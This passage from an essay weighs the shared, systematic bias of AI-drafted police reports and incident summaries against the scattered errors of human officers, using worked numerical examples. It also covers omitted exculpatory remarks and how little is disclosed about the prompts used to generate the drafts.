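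The officers complained that ADA included everyone mentioned in a call and couldn't identify what was important. They prioritised the "points to prove", the things a prosecutor must establish for a particular offence. This is sensible police work, but an officer who selects for proof of the offence may cut a remark that helps the suspect, which a less selective program might keep. The officers asked for the next version to organise information by points to prove, which could make the software omit such remarks too.

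Nobody seems to have given officers and software the same recordings, had them write separate reports, and counted how many of the facts for and against the suspect each report kept. That experiment would settle the question for police reports. For employers' video clips, chatbot companies' referrals and audits of AI agents, there doesn't appear to be even a blind comparison of quality.

### A small tilt in every report

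Even if AI reports are less slanted than human ones, they could do more harm in some situations if they all slant the same way. Suppose an employer rates the seriousness of each incident involving a driver from 0 to 100. Human supervisors are always wrong by 10 points, but half are too harsh and half too lenient. The software is wrong by only 2 points, but it is always too harsh.

For a single incident, the software is clearly better. But if a different, randomly chosen supervisor rates each incident, their errors tend to cancel out. The typical error in the average of n ratings is 10/√n, which is 2 points after 25 incidents and 1 point after 100. The software's average is 2 points too harsh however many incidents it rates, so a driver with a long record would get a fairer average from the erratic supervisors.

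This doesn't apply when each report leads to its own decision. Suppose a prosecutor has 1,000 criminal cases whose true strength is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and charges everyone at 50 or above. If the reports were 10 points too harsh half the time and 10 points too lenient the other half, the prosecutor would wrongly charge 50 people and wrongly let 50 go. If they were always 2 points too harsh, the prosecutor would wrongly charge 20 and wrongly let nobody go. The small tilt is better here, even for suspects as a group.

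A shared bias is also harder to spot. If two officers describe the same arrest and one exaggerates, a lawyer can point to the contradiction, but if both used the same software, its mistake may appear in both reports and look like confirmation. A sergeant can learn to discount the reports of an officer who always makes suspects sound aggressive, but only because other officers' reports sound different.

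In an article that Techdirt reprinted, EFF asked what Draft One does when somebody keeps saying "yeah" just to show that they are listening. If the software took this as agreement, it could make the same mistake about everyone with that habit. Officers would sometimes make this mistake too, but many would remember how the person had said it.

Some evidence suggests that AI selection is more uniform than human selection. When Cho and colleagues had o1 summarise each ruling three times for the same role, the summaries showed no significant differences in bias. In Hertfordshire, the human statements varied more in style than the AI ones. But different models can slant the same document in different ways, and police departments don't all buy the same product.

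The argument also assumes that human errors cancel out, and they may not. Officers have similar training, work for the same side and face the same complaints, so their errors may run in the same direction. Nobody has measured how much officers or software skew reports, but if officers made suspects look 5 points worse on average and software made them look 2 points worse, switching to software would be fairer both in single cases and over many.

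A shared bias is at least easier to correct, since one change to a prompt can affect every later report, while changing the habits of thousands of officers takes years. But someone has to find the bias first, and Ian Adams pointed out on the RTI podcast that California's disclosure law doesn't require companies to reveal the instructions used to generate their drafts.
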